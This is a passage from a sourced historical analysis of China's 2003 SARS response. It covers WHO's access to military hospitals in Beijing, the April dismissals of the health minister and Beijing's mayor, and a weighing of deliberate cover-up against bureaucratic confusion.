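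Chinese officials also began to release better figures. On 2 April, Guangdong reported 361 new cases and nine deaths for March. Later research found that 319 of its patients had fallen ill that month, so the count looks fairly complete (some people reported in March would have fallen ill in February). On 4 April, the ministry started to send WHO daily electronic reports for each province, beginning with 30 cases and three deaths for the first two days of the month, according to WHO's *Flash report* (2003). The daily reports improved the data from places that counted honestly, but they still left out the patients missing from Beijing's count, because the ministry could only pass on the city's figures faster.

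### Into the army's hospitals

On 9 April, the day after *Time* published Jiang's accusations, the WHO team met Wu Yi, a vice-premier and former trade negotiator. She told them she had sent crews to two provinces to investigate outbreaks and promised better updates on case numbers. According to *Time* (2003), she also said that worry was keeping her awake and that she was taking sleeping pills. The team left hoping they had found an ally.

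On 11 April 2003, WHO added Beijing to its list of affected areas, which were places with signs of local chains of infection. This openly contradicted the government's official position that Beijing's patients had caught the disease elsewhere. The listing also gave doctors abroad reason to suspect SARS in feverish travellers from Beijing, because recent travel to an affected area was one of WHO's criteria for a suspect case.

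There is much better evidence that the team entered the army's hospitals on 15 April than on 9 April, the date given in one account. Voice of America's *WHO Still Unable to Visit SARS Patients in Chinese Military Hospitals* (2003), published on the 15th, cites a report on WHO's website that the authorities had not yet given permission. The next day, PBS NewsHour's *SARS in Beijing Worse Than Chinese Officials Reported* (2003) said that the team had visited hospitals Nos. 301 and 309 on Tuesday the 15th. The earlier date may come from the meeting with Wu, where the team could have raised the subject.

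The team saw SARS patients in these hospitals and received data on new cases, although No. 309 had moved many of its patients out beforehand. At a WHO press conference in Beijing on 16 April, Wolfgang Preiser, a German virologist on the team, said there was "no doubt" that the army had cases it had not officially reported. He also said the army's reporting system did not seem to connect with the city's. Team members would not say how many cases they had seen, because Chinese officials had told them to keep their findings confidential.

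Alan Schnur estimated that the city as a whole had 100 to 200 probable cases, compared with 37 in the official count. He called this a "guesstimate", based on information from health workers and other sources, and on his knowledge of the city's health system.

According to later data, the true total was about twice the top of Schnur's range, but many of those patients had not yet reached a hospital. His estimate was probably close to the total the authorities could have found by adding up their own reports.

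According to the Los Angeles Times, the team also found that Guangdong was better than Beijing at isolating patients, tracing infections and informing the public, and that the province included the army's cases in its statistics. An accurate count was therefore possible despite the army's secrecy.

Henk Bekedam, WHO's representative in China, told reporters he had warned the government that the international community "does not trust your figures", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Health experts say China underreporting SARS cases*. The team added that health officials had misled the foreign press a week earlier when they said their total included military patients.

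### The price of access

Bekedam's remark shows that WHO told the government what it had found before it told the press, and that it accepted limits on what it could publish. So on 16 April, the people with the best evidence about the army's hospitals could confirm that cases existed but could not say how many.

WHO was also careful about assigning blame. According to Fox News, its investigators attributed the gap to a "reporting problem" and did not call it a cover-up. That is hard to reconcile with the team's complaint about misleading statements, but both could be honest. The team knew that the official total left out the army's patients, but may not have known who had decided to exclude them or why.

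Schnur's estimate partly got around the restriction. Because he drew on health workers and other sources, he could give a figure for the whole city without releasing the army's data. It is unclear whether he intended this. The estimate depended on WHO having an office in Beijing with its own contacts, which a visiting team would have lacked.

The bargain prevented WHO from telling doctors in Beijing which hospitals had patients and how many, which they needed to know. Investigators still could not see medical records. WHO's need to stay on good terms with China may also have made it too generous earlier, as when on 31 March it passed on the city's account of its improved surveillance without pointing out how little the team could check.

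The case for the bargain is that WHO had no right to be in any of these places, so a team that published figures it had promised to withhold could have lost its access to Beijing's hospitals, and perhaps to the rest of the country. A week later, another WHO team was visiting hospitals in Shanghai and checking how the city traced contacts. WHO probably got a good deal on 16 April, because journalists could report that the official total was false without the army's exact numbers. The arrangement would have worked much worse if WHO had said nothing, as it was free to do.

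### The advisory for Beijing

WHO advised against non-essential travel to Beijing and Shanxi on 23 April, three days after the government admitted to hundreds of previously unreported cases in the capital. The advisory could have prompted that admission only if leaders saw the advisory coming and hoped to prevent it.

Toronto received the same advisory on the same day, although Canada had shared its figures with WHO. The advisories were based on the risk to travellers, regardless of how honest a government had been. This makes sense medically, but it gives governments an incentive to underreport cases. Beijing avoided an advisory while it claimed 37 cases and received one as soon as it reported a figure closer to the truth. In May, WHO argued that concealment carries "a very high price", starting with lost credibility. Beijing did suffer for its concealment, but an official who had followed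 events that April might have concluded that reporting a high case count was damaging even when the count was accurate.

The advisory gave WHO a reason to ask for more information. On 24 April, WHO proposed a meeting with Beijing's disease experts to go over how the city reported cases. By 28 April, the government had stopped hiding its total but was still not sharing details of the cases. The official count had reached 1,199 cases and 59 deaths, with 96 new cases that day, and Bekedam said WHO did not know who the 96 were. WHO needed to know what types of cases they were and where they were occurring to judge whether the city's measures were working, and he said it was "high time" this information became available, according to PBS NewsHour (2003).

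On 23 May, WHO lifted the advisory for Hong Kong and Guangdong because of significant improvement in both. Advisories remained for Beijing, Hebei, Inner Mongolia, Shanxi, Tianjin and Taiwan (UN News, 2003). An area could get off the list only if WHO believed that its outbreak was fading, which required figures WHO could trust. The prospect of having the advisory lifted probably did more for openness in these weeks than its announcement had. While in force, the advisories also did economic damage, including to places that had reported honestly.

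### Which levers worked

| Lever | When WHO used it | What followed | Does the timing suggest an effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private letters and complaints | 12, 17 and 20 February; 11 March | Assurances that all was under control; a team allowed into Beijing only | Very little |
| Global alert | 12 and 15 March | The health minister accepted a mission, which reached Guangdong three weeks later | Some, but Brundtland's complaint and Hong Kong's outbreak came at the same time |
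| Missions | From late February | Agreement that Guangdong's cases were SARS; discovery of unreported army cases | Yes, once the experts could see patients |
| Briefings to embassies and the press | Mainly 16 April | A Politburo meeting and a national "war" on the virus by 17 April; a corrected count on 20 April | Yes, but Jiang's letter was adding to the pressure |
| Travel advisory | 2 April for Hong Kong and Guangdong; 23 April for Beijing | Access to Guangdong on the same day; Beijing had already corrected its count | Probably coincidence in both cases, though it may have kept data flowing afterwards |

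The global alert had its clearest effect outside mainland China. *Severe acute respiratory syndrome* (2003), WHO's notice of 2 April, reported that countries had stepped up surveillance since 12 March and that prompt isolation had stopped further spread where they found cases. WHO was assessing its own measure, but the alert did give foreign hospitals the warning that Guangdong's authorities had withheld.

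The press conference is the most convincing case of pressure on China itself, because the government began to reverse course a day later. Given the short interval, however, leaders may have already planned the Politburo meeting, and they also had to consider Jiang's story, WHO's earlier private warnings and perhaps their own doubts about the figures. Embassies mattered too, because the governments that WHO briefed were deciding what to tell their own travellers and companies.

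Fidler attributes China's retreats to information from outside the government, starting with the February e-mail and ending with the doctors who contradicted Beijing's count. The sequence of events supports him, but he goes too far when he argues that governments lose their reason to hide an outbreak once they are certain to be found out quickly. Beijing's undercount lasted more than six weeks, long enough for an official to hope that the disease would die out before the truth came out. Unofficial information also did little on its own. The e-mail of 10 February led to two months of polite assurances. Beijing seems to have been moved by a public statement that its figures were wrong, made by inspectors who had seen the patients themselves. WHO could not make such a statement until 16 April, 65 days after the e-mail arrived.

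## The policy reversal and the dismissals of April 2003

On 17 April 2003, the day after WHO's experts said publicly that Beijing's figures were wrong, the Politburo Standing Committee ordered officials to stop covering up SARS cases. Three days later, the party removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. China's leaders had already been meeting about the disease for two weeks, with little effect on what officials reported.

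### From 2 to 18 April

SARS was one of four items on the agenda when Premier Wen Jiabao chaired a State Council meeting on 2 April. *PRC Monthly Chronology* (Liu 2003) lists the others as the government's work for the year, the structure of a new banking regulator, and draft rules on traditional Chinese medicine. The State Council accepted the health ministry's briefing and declared the disease "under effective control". It also created a small group to lead prevention work and report promptly to WHO. The health minister, Zhang Wenkang, headed the group, so the ministry remained responsible for checking its own figures.

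On 13 April, Wen told a national conference on SARS that the situation was "extremely grave", while repeating that it was under effective control. He said that all areas and departments must "unify their thinking" with the centre's arrangements, which Fewsmith takes as a hint of frustration. Willy Lam, a Hong Kong journalist, wrote in China Brief that around this time the State Council also told officials and medical staff to "speak with one voice" about SARS, meaning that they should follow the central line in public. Anyone who received both messages had good reason to keep repeating the ministry's number.

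The government had nevertheless begun to look for the missing patients. Gao Qiang, a vice-minister of health, later said that an inspection team of hundreds had been visiting Beijing's hospitals and registering patients since 15 April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Admits SARS Outbreak Far Worse, Fires 2 Key Officials*. The inspections began two days before the Standing Committee met, so somebody senior already doubted the official count.

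Hu Jintao chaired the Standing Committee's meeting on 17 April. In the published report, the committee still claimed "obvious results" in fighting the disease, but told officials to report regularly to the public and not to delay or hide anything. State television reported the order as "no delay and no deceit in reporting", according to VOA's *Chinese Leaders Order Better Reporting of SARS Cases* (2003). The leaders also promised to punish officials who falsified figures or held them back.

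Zhang's job seemed safe the next day. He agreed with WHO on a new case definition that would raise Beijing's total, and the state news agency Xinhua reported that he was a deputy head of a new SARS task force for the city. The other deputies were Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong, and Wang Qian of the army's General Logistics Department, which ran the military hospitals. Liu Qi, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, led the task force, so the ministry, the city and the army's health system now had to answer to one person.

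### The press conference of 20 April

On the morning of Sunday 20 April, officials were still telling foreign reporters that Zhang and Meng would speak at that day's press conference, but neither came. Gao presented the new figures live on national television and, when a reporter asked about dismissals, denied knowing of any. Less than an hour later, Xinhua reported in three one-line items that the party's Central Committee had removed Zhang as party secretary of the health ministry and Meng as deputy party secretary of Beijing, and that Gao had taken over Zhang's party post. Xinhua gave no reasons.

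Fewsmith concludes that the leaders must have decided at the last minute, because they had given both men more responsibility two days earlier. Gao's count may have prompted the decision. It covered patients up to Friday 18 April, so the leaders probably saw the full total only after they had announced the task force. This is a guess from the dates, because nobody who took part has described the decision.

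### Why the party's order worked

Yanzhong Huang, in the Institute of Medicine volume, contrasts the weak response to the State Council's meeting of 2 April with the full mobilisation that followed 17 April. He attributes the mobilisation to the party's ability to signal its priorities to the government "loudly and clearly". The health minister could not command Liu Qi or the army, but the Standing Committee ranked above Liu, and its leader, Hu, was also a vice-chairman of the commission that ran the army. After 17 April, the party also held local party secretaries responsible for SARS in their areas, along with the governors and mayors below them.

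But the messages at the two meetings also differed. At the first, officials heard that the problem was under control, which gave them nothing to do. Wen's warning of 13 April is a better comparison because he did sound alarmed, and Beijing's official count still stood at 37 several days later. However, he also softened the warning with the usual reassurance and, as far as anyone reported, did not threaten to punish anyone.

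It is also debatable whether the order or the dismissals made the army release its figures. Fewsmith thinks that military hospitals began to do so only with the dismissals, and Lam, in *Crises Chisel at the PLA's Credibility*, agrees. Yet officials said that the total Gao announced, which ran to 18 April, included patients in Beijing's military hospitals. If they were right, the army had begun to report its cases before the dismissals. The dismissals probably mattered more to provincial officials, who learned from them that the threat of punishment was real.

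### Why these two men

The simplest explanation is that the party held the two men accountable for hiding the epidemic. Zhang himself had given the false figure of 12 cases, and his ministry had insisted that its totals included cases in army hospitals. The day after the dismissals, state newspapers criticised both men for negligence, according to a Reuters analysis in *Dawn*. Huang quotes *The Economist*'s view that the sequence of bungle, exposure, outcry and resignation almost looked like politics in a democracy.

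Dismissing officials for concealing an epidemic was new. Human Rights Watch contrasted the dismissals with the handling of HIV in Henan province, where commercial blood collection had infected large numbers of people. Chen Kuiyuan was Henan's party chief from 2000 to 2002, when police detained and expelled journalists who tried to report on the disease. In January 2003, he became president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Officials deciding that winter whether to hide SARS had just seen that an official could keep an epidemic quiet without damaging his career.

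Ministers had lost their jobs over earlier disasters. The petroleum minister was removed in 1980 after an oil rig collapsed, though Fewsmith links his removal to a factional struggle. In 1988, the railways minister and the head of civil aviation lost their posts after train and plane crashes. The railways minister, Ding Guan'gen, played bridge with Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, and later ran the party's propaganda department for a decade.

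The party never accused Zhang or Meng of lying, which weakens the accountability explanation. Gao denied a cover-up and blamed recently confirmed cases and hospitals that did not share figures. PBS NewsHour quotes the party's head of personnel as saying that Meng's replacement would improve prevention work and ensure "overall stability in the capital".

Others see the two men as scapegoats. Zhang had no authority over military hospitals, and Fewsmith writes that he apparently knew what was happening but could not control it. Meng had been mayor for only three months and ranked below Liu Qi. In Pomfret's article *In China's Crisis Has A Political Edge*, an unnamed government source said that Liu and Jia Qinglin, a former Beijing party secretary who had joined the Standing Committee, "knew the extent of the problem" and suppressed it. The accusation comes from one anonymous person, at a time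 when supporters of Hu and Wen had an interest in blaming Jiang Zemin's associates.

The scapegoat explanation fits Meng better than Zhang. Zhang had no power over the army, so he might not have had its figures. But he could have said that they were missing, and his ministry instead said the opposite.

A third explanation is factional politics. Zhang, a former military doctor, had been Jiang's personal physician, and Meng had been an official of the Communist Youth League, which Hu once headed. Mulvenon thinks the leaders dismissed Meng, the mayor, purely to balance the loss of a Jiang ally with the loss of a Hu ally, and that Meng's superior, Liu Qi, kept his post because he was close to Jiang. But the evidence is mostly the men's career histories, and an expert interviewed by the Council on Foreign Relations added the caveat "if these reports of factionalism are accurate".

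Zhang's false statements are enough to explain his dismissal, but Meng's dismissal is harder to explain without politics. Someone from the city had to be dismissed over Beijing's concealment, and Liu was either too senior or too well connected to be chosen.

### Wu Yi and Wang Qishan

Wu Yi, a vice-premier, succeeded Zhang as minister, while Gao ran the ministry day to day as its party secretary and executive vice-minister. Wu had spent 26 years in the oil industry, served as a vice-mayor of Beijing, and helped negotiate China's entry into the World Trade Organization. According to Lam's *China Brief* article, the leaders had already chosen her in late March to handle SARS because both Chinese and foreigners trusted her, and she had gone to Guangzhou and scolded local officials.

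Wu's rank mattered more than her experience. Zhang had been junior to the party secretaries of Beijing and Guangdong, but Wu sat in the Politburo with both, so for the first time in the epidemic the health ministry had a head they could not easily ignore.

Wang Qishan, the new mayor, had run the China Construction Bank and served as deputy governor of Guangdong, and was party secretary of Hainan when he was appointed. He was the son-in-law of Yao Yilin, a former vice-premier. Fewsmith connects both Wu and Wang with the previous premier, Zhu Rongji, and argues that the leaders chose them because they could make stubborn local bureaucracies cooperate. If the party had cared only about factional balance, it would more likely have replaced each dismissed official with someone from his own camp.

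Wang quickly had a hospital for SARS patients built at Xiaotangshan, outside the city. Fewsmith suspects he did this partly to demonstrate his authority, though Beijing badly needed the beds. The army sent 1,200 medical staff, with Jiang's approval, and the hospital took its first patients on 1 May.

A scholar in Beijing told the Los Angeles Times that losing a party post was an "unmistakable signal" that a government career was over. This was roughly true of Zhang, who afterwards held only ceremonial positions. Meng became governor of Shanxi but lost that job too in September 2008, after a mining disaster killed many people at Linfen. A Chinese newspaper profile from February 2010 put his time in charge at 93 days in Beijing and 377 in Shanxi, and reported that some community workers in his neighbourhood doubted whether anyone could blame him for such things. He spent more than a year at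 home before the last line of a Xinhua report on 24 January 2010 mentioned that he had chaired a meeting as deputy secretary of the committee for central party bodies.

### The campaign

From then on, every province had to report each day's cases by noon the next day, and state media published the figures. Officials also had to show that they were preventing new cases. On 21 April, the State Council cancelled the week-long May Day holiday to keep people from travelling. Gao had said the day before that this would cause "great losses" in tourism revenue. On 23 April, the State Council decided to set up a national headquarters under Wu Yi to direct the campaign. It also created a fund of 2 billion yuan ($250 million) for county hospitals, equipment in poorer regions, and the treatment of farmers and the urban poor. Local governments added 7 billion yuan. Beijing closed its state schools on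 24 April, at first for two weeks.

Local officials moved quickly, even in places far from the outbreak. On 22 April, the tourism bureau of Liyang, a city in the eastern province of Jiangsu, banned travel firms from organising long-distance tours or receiving visitors from affected areas. Guangdong mobilised 80 million people to clean houses and streets. Villages put up roadside booths to examine everyone who entered or left. By 7 May, Beijing had quarantined 18,000 people.

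Few officials consulted residents, and some residents fought back. In a town near Tianjin, thousands ransacked a building that they believed would house SARS patients, although officials said it was only for observing contacts and travellers. In Zhejiang, several thousand people joined a violent protest over six people quarantined after a trip to Beijing. Huang blames such incidents partly on the earlier secrecy, which had left people unwilling to believe official explanations.

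The State Council's inspection teams searched records in 26 provinces for unreported cases. By 8 May, according to Xinhua, the authorities had punished at least 120 officials. Separate reports gave figures of 63 in Inner Mongolia, 12 in Anhui, 11 in Shandong and seven in the city of Changsha. One estimate put the national total at nearly 1,000 by the end of May. Many accounts called these punishments unprecedented, but Xinhua pointed out that Hunan had disciplined more than 60 officials during the 1998 floods.

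It is unclear how many of the 120 officials had hidden cases. Fewsmith writes that they lost their jobs for dereliction of duty, Huang that the authorities "fired or penalized" them for a slack response, and Human Rights Watch that more than 100 were dismissed for underreporting. The reasons matter because officials who expect to be punished for having an outbreak have more reason to hide one.

### How fast cases fell

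The official total kept rising steeply for the rest of April. Beijing reported another 109 cases on 21 April, and the mainland's total reached 1,959, according to CIDRAP News' *Chinese SARS numbers soar with disclosure of Beijing cases* (2003). By 29 April the total was 3,303, with 148 deaths, according to CCTV's *Chronology of China's fight against SARS since April 20* (2003), an average increase of 168 cases a day. Some of these patients had been ill for weeks before they were counted.

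At that rate, the mainland would have passed its final total of 5,327 cases on about 11 May. New cases continued into June, so the daily number must have dropped sharply in the first half of May. Fewsmith, writing about three weeks after the dismissals, says that new cases in Beijing were reportedly falling. The epidemic slowed nationwide in late May, and the last two patients left Beijing's Ditan Hospital on 16 August.

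The campaign probably explains only part of the fall in cases. The timing fits. Infected people took up to about ten days to fall ill and several more to be counted, so measures that began around 23 April could have had little effect on the figures before early May. But Cowling and colleagues found that each patient in Beijing was infecting far fewer people by 20 April than nine days earlier. Quarantine and school closures may have shortened an epidemic that contact tracing and better hospital precautions had already slowed.

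### Who kept their posts

No senior leader in Guangdong is known to have lost his post over SARS, although the province had kept its first report secret and stopped press coverage in February. Zhang Dejiang, its party secretary, stayed in the Politburo. Lam thought the best candidate for blame was Li Changchun. Li had run Guangdong for about four years before he joined the Standing Committee in November 2002 and took charge of propaganda. He was responsible for the province's poor public health system and for much of the media's silence. On 25 April, he chaired the meeting that set the propaganda line for the campaign.

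Hu and Wen also bore some responsibility. Hu had led the party since November, and Wen had vouched for the ministry's figures on 2 April. According to the Congressional Research Service, Chinese leaders apologised in April for their failures, but Hu and Wen both kept their posts. Cheng Li, a specialist on Chinese politics, told the Los Angeles Times (2003) in May that Hu would probably be in trouble if the country could not control SARS fairly quickly. A commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2003) predicted more changes at the top if the epidemic lasted into the autumn. Hu Angang, an economist at Tsinghua University, wanted the National People's Congress to set up a special committee to investigate, according to another *China Brief* article by Lam.

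By mid-May, the party had punished more than 120 civilian officials and, as far as Lam could find, no military officers. The army was still withholding information. Soldiers made up an estimated 8% of China's cases, but Keiji Fukuda of WHO complained in mid-May that civilian authorities were not getting key details about those cases. On 14 May, the head of the General Logistics Department announced that there were no cases among the troops.

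The party and the army did punish senior officers over an accident on a navy submarine that killed all 70 people on board that spring. By June they had dismissed the navy's commander, its political commissar and two other senior officers. The army had announced the accident itself, but to punish a hospital commander over SARS, it would first have had to admit that its hospitals had concealed cases.

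## Deliberate cover-up or bureaucratic confusion

On 20 April 2003, at the press conference where officials raised Beijing's SARS case count about ninefold, Vice-minister Gao Qiang said, "We have not discovered any locality or place that has intentionally hidden these statistics." Gordon Chang, who quotes him in China Brief, blamed the epidemic on "official deception and indifference".

Chang argues that officials knew the disease was spreading and chose to hide it. Gao's explanation is closer to confusion, in which officials did not know what they were dealing with, disagreed about it, or could not make other offices share information. Some officials may have hidden what they knew while others were confused, so neither explanation has to account for everything that happened between January and April.

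### The chlamydia error

The best evidence for confusion is that the Chinese CDC got the cause wrong. On 18 February, a week after Guangdong's press conferences, it announced that the probable cause was chlamydia. Its chief virologist, Hong Tao, had found signs of chlamydia in lung tissue from two patients who had died. According to the Institute of Medicine chapter, he had only those two samples.

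Wei and colleagues think early patients did have chlamydia as well as SARS, so Hong probably saw what he reported. But he was wrong to conclude that chlamydia had caused the outbreak. To show that, he would have needed to find it in most patients and demonstrate that drugs against it helped.

Doctors in Guangdong already had reason to doubt him. Chlamydia usually responds to antibiotics, but the province had announced on 11 February that no drug worked against the disease, and its case definition relied partly on antibiotics failing.

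Attenborough (2010), in *'Promoted by Hong Tao, the Chlamydia Hypothesis Had Become Well Established...'*, went back to the original data and concluded that Hong does not deserve to be remembered as inept. Attenborough also examines how an influential popular account came to portray him as a scientist who promoted a false discovery, stifled debate and delayed the international response by weeks, a portrayal that later histories repeated. The usual story is that Hong's seniority discouraged others from objecting. Despite Attenborough's conclusion, junior scientists may have deferred to Hong's rank whether or not he wanted them to.

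At least one eminent doctor objected publicly. Zhong Nanshan, who ran a respiratory disease institute in Guangzhou, told a news conference in Beijing that the government's views on SARS were without merit. He spoke before the mid-April reversal, according to Chang.

The wrong diagnosis is a poor excuse for failing to warn other provinces. Nine days before Hong's announcement, Guangdong had told its hospitals how to isolate patients and protect staff, even though it did not know the cause. The ministry could have sent the same advice to every province in February.

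### The coronavirus finding

On 26 February, eight days after Hong's announcement, researchers at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences in Beijing had electron microscope images of a coronavirus. Enserink (2003) reports in *Science* that the academy was the first to isolate the virus but did not publicise it because the finding did not match the official line that chlamydia caused the outbreak. Nobody told WHO about the finding. The University of Hong Kong announced a new coronavirus on 27 March, 29 days after the academy's researchers had the images.

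This was concealment in the strict sense, since the researchers knowingly withheld what they had seen. But an image of a virus was weak evidence that it caused the disease. In March, laboratories in Hong Kong and Germany reported similar evidence for a different family, the paramyxoviruses, which cause measles and mumps. CIDRAP reported that experts in WHO's laboratory network were considering whether two new viruses had to act together to cause the disease. The academy's researchers could reasonably have doubted that a few images would overturn the chief virologist's opinion.

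Honest confusion is a better explanation for how the chlamydia error started than for why it lasted. The foreign laboratories shared their wrong answers and tested one another's ideas, and by 16 April WHO could confirm that a coronavirus was the cause. Chinese state media were still reporting chlamydia findings on 4 April, 45 days after Hong's announcement and eight days after Hong Kong's.

Scientists seem to have kept quiet in private too. Hong Kong's SARS Expert Committee notes that academics in the city were in contact with mainland colleagues but passed on no unusual findings. It is unclear whether the health ministry knew about the coronavirus. Wei and colleagues write that evidence of a coronavirus from an independent group, probably the academy's, "did not gain the attention of the Chinese government". Officials may have ignored the evidence or never heard of it.

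If WHO had known in February to look for a coronavirus first, its laboratories might have had a test some weeks sooner. Beijing's strict rules for confirming cases would then have been harder to defend, because the best argument for them was that doctors had no reliable test.

### Fragmented authoritarianism

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and David Lampton helped to develop the model of "fragmented authoritarianism", in which ministries, provinces and the army have to bargain because each controls something that the others need. This pattern of bargaining made the health ministry weak.

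The search for the virus fits the explanation of bureaucratic confusion well. While the Chinese CDC was negotiating with local centres for samples that only it could legally hold, researchers from other government bodies went to Guangdong many times and returned without any. The military academy, which had evidently obtained some, was outside the civilian health system, and the ministry handled relations with WHO. To identify and announce the virus, China needed the samples, the legal right to hold them, the academy's finding and the ministry's contact with WHO, and no single office controlled all four.

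Similar problems affected the control of the disease. Medical staff in Guangzhou blamed its spread on poor communication between the provincial and city health authorities. Beijing's city government apparently thought it could manage alone and refused the health ministry's help. Baopu Liu (2003), in *Containing SARS*, argues that the outbreak surprised even China's leaders by revealing a "rusty and inflexible" bureaucracy.

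The model has limits, however. The Institute of Medicine chapter cites the political scientist Michel Oksenberg's objection that it offers only a static description. The bureaucracy was just as fragmented in late April, when officials reported hundreds of cases they had left out a week earlier. Guangdong had both army and civilian hospitals, yet it included the army's patients in its statistics.

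Fragmentation also does not explain why official mistakes almost always made the epidemic look smaller, since offices that fail to coordinate can double-count patients as easily as they can miss them.

### What officials must have known

Some actions make sense only if the people involved knew the truth. Staff who drove SARS patients around Beijing in ambulances while WHO inspected their hospital knew what the patients had. Guangdong's propaganda officials knew about the disease when they banned coverage of it, because the province had announced it 12 days earlier. One Beijing hospital had apparently reported more patients than the ministry announced for the whole city.

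Several accounts describe orders to keep quiet. Jiang Yanyong reported one from a ministry briefing in early March. *The Red Plague*, a New Atlantis essay on a book by Karl Taro Greenfeld, describes a broader government instruction known as "the Three No's", which barred doctors from sharing information about the virus with the media, contacting other medical workers, or alerting international bodies such as WHO.

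Without the original order, it is hard to tell how widely it applied or who approved it. If the account is accurate, the ban on contacting other medical workers is the most damaging part. Officials could claim that keeping the news from the public prevented panic, but stopping doctors from warning each other put hospital staff at risk and made the outbreak harder to control. Doctors could still have reported to their superiors under the order, so officials could have received the information they were keeping from everyone else.

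Officials could also mislead people without giving a false figure. Nieman Reports accuses the health ministry and the Chinese media of using the deaths of two Europeans to make SARS look like a foreign disease. Carlo Urbani, an Italian doctor, fell ill after treating patients in Hanoi, and Pekka Aro, a Finnish official of the International Labour Organization, was said to have caught the virus on a flight from Bangkok. The coverage left out that the Hanoi outbreak had started with an infection from Guangdong. Editors anywhere would have reported these deaths, so the coverage alone is weak evidence of intent, but it suited a government that was still calling Beijing's cases "imported".

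### Three tests

The two explanations lead to different expectations about official figures:

- **Direction of errors.** Confused officials should make mistakes in both directions, while officials who are hiding an outbreak should only understate it.
- **Corrections.** Confused officials should correct their figures when they get new information. Officials who are hiding cases should wait until someone exposes them.
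- **Private and public figures.** Confused officials should use the same figures in private as in public. In a cover-up, the private figures should be higher.

Reporting delays complicate the comparison of errors, because even honest counts run low while an epidemic is growing. But delay can explain only a limited undercount. With cases growing by 12% a day, as they did in Beijing, the official count would be a tenth of the true one only if patients took about 20 days to enter the statistics, and in early April they took about eight.

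This allows a rough breakdown of Beijing's undercount. On 14 April, about 330 of the city's estimated 365 patients were missing from the official figure. Allowing for ordinary delay, honest officials would have known of about 140 patients, or closer to 200 if WHO's estimate and the hospitals' figures are a better guide. Delay therefore accounts for half to two-thirds of the missing patients. The other 100 to 165 were already in some office's or hospital's records, but the army had not shared them or officials had left them out.

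Doctors made mistakes in both directions, as the corrections in Dongcheng district showed, but far too few to explain the ministry's total. On 12 May, Gail Henderson told the Congressional-Executive Commission on China that there were still problems in defining cases and urged caution about the statistics.

| Phase | Direction of errors | What led to corrections | Private and public figures |
|---|---|---|---|
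| Guangdong, up to 11 February | **Confusion:** the 305 announced cases were close to an honest count | **Unclear:** hospitals had to report cases from 3 February, but the public heard only after rumours spread | **Cover-up:** health officials had a secret report two weeks before the public heard anything |
| The ministry, February and March | **Unclear:** it kept saying that the disease was under control, but Guangdong's cases really were falling | **Leans to cover-up:** it admitted that the disease had spread beyond Guangdong only after WHO's experts arrived | **Cover-up,** if Jiang's account of the March briefing is right |
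| Beijing, March to 20 April | **Cover-up:** the official count was about a tenth of the true one | **Leans to cover-up:** the correction followed Jiang's letter and WHO's press conference | **Cover-up:** hospital counts and an internal ministry report were far higher than the public figure |

Comparing private and public figures is the most informative, because concealment depends on what officials knew, but it also relies most on anonymous or second-hand sources. Corrections are harder to interpret, because the people who exposed the undercount also supplied new information. When WHO's experts said on 16 April that army patients were missing from the count, an honest minister could have been learning this from them. Gao's inspectors had started registering patients in Beijing's hospitals the day before, which suggests that officials were not only reacting to WHO, but that was a week after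 *Time* published Jiang's figures.

Officials in Guangdong hid the outbreak from the public but probably did not understand how dangerous it was. If they had, they would have had every reason to warn hospitals properly in January, which they could have done without telling the public. The secret report did not mention that the disease seemed contagious.

The health ministry's conduct is the hardest to classify. Its experts had been in Guangzhou since 20 January, and a second team went on 9 February under a vice-minister. The ministry told WHO and the provincial health bureaus about the outbreak, then did little for weeks. This could have been concealment or inaction. Yanzhong Huang, who testified alongside Henderson, named "coverup and inaction" as two separate problems. In his account, each level of government takes its cue from the one above, so nothing happens if the leaders show no interest.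 A ministry waiting for instructions could have left other provinces unprepared without anyone deciding to hide the disease from them. Inaction does not explain the March order to keep quiet, if Jiang was right about it.

The most important unknown about Beijing is how many cases the ministry had on file on 3 April, when Zhang Wenkang announced 12. If it had reports of only about 12, he was repeating a wrong number passed up to him and was at fault mainly for vouching for it, but if it had reports of dozens, he lied. Nobody has published those files. The evidence against the ministry is much stronger for mid-April, when it reportedly had far higher figures in an internal document.

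### How confusion and concealment fed each other

Both explanations can be true, because a fragmented system makes cases easier to hide. The ministry could say that army hospitals were independent. The city could refuse help and keep the ministry's staff away from its hospitals. When an army patient moved to a civilian hospital, each side could leave the other to report the case. Officials in Beijing could often hide these patients by not asking for the figures, whereas under a single chain of command they would have had to falsify the figures.

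Some officials probably avoided asking the army for its case figures. A minister who asked risked either a refusal, which would have shown how weak he was, or a number he would have had to report. If he did not ask, he could truthfully say that he had no reports of more cases. Courts in some countries call this wilful blindness, which is distinct from both simple confusion and knowing concealment. But the ministry's officials went further and claimed that their total included the army's patients.

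Secrecy also left officials less informed. Because Guangdong's report was secret, doctors elsewhere could not recognise the disease, so their hospitals reported fewer cases. Central leaders relied on a ministry that got its figures from those hospitals. If Premier Wen Jiabao believed the ministry's briefing of 2 April, he was misled by a system that he helped to run.

Huang's chapter combines the two explanations. He writes that "SARS is a natural disaster, not a humanmade one" in the sense that even countries such as Canada struggled to control it, but he blames the government's inaction and secrecy for turning the outbreak into a crisis. Yang (2026), a political scientist who has studied the early outbreak in Wuhan, similarly attributes the failures there to the interaction of institutional design, bureaucratic incentives and political control.

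Fidler puts more weight on intent. In *SARS, Governance and the Globalization of Disease*, he writes that the government tried to suppress information from November 2002 to early February 2003, then admitted the outbreak but tried to cover up its extent until 17 April. This account fits Beijing's conduct well, but November is too early a start because nobody had recognised the disease then. The account also puts Guangdong's fairly honest February count in the same stage as Beijing's false April counts.

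Chinese accounts acknowledge weak institutions more readily than deception. Before the reversal, the official *China Daily* claimed the government had shown "the highest degree of responsibility" in dealing with SARS. In his denial on 20 April, Gao blamed poor coordination, which allowed him to correct the figures without saying that anyone had lied. His denial is hard to reconcile with the Politburo Standing Committee's order three days earlier to stop hiding cases. Wei and colleagues at Shenzhen University write that the government did not recognise the severity of the epidemic or inform the public promptly. They also warn against "administrative interference" in public health investigations, but they do not describe a cover-up.

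The mixed view is plausible partly because it can fit almost any evidence. But it does make one testable prediction, that officials further from the patients should have known less. The evidence broadly supports this. In mid-April, hospital staff and district offices knew of many more patients than the city admitted, while central leaders were still trying to learn what the army had left out.

However, the leaders could have learned more by ordering a hospital-by-hospital count in March. No rule or rival office could have stopped the Standing Committee from doing so, and the public record does not show whether anyone proposed it.

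## The reforms after 2003 and their test in Wuhan

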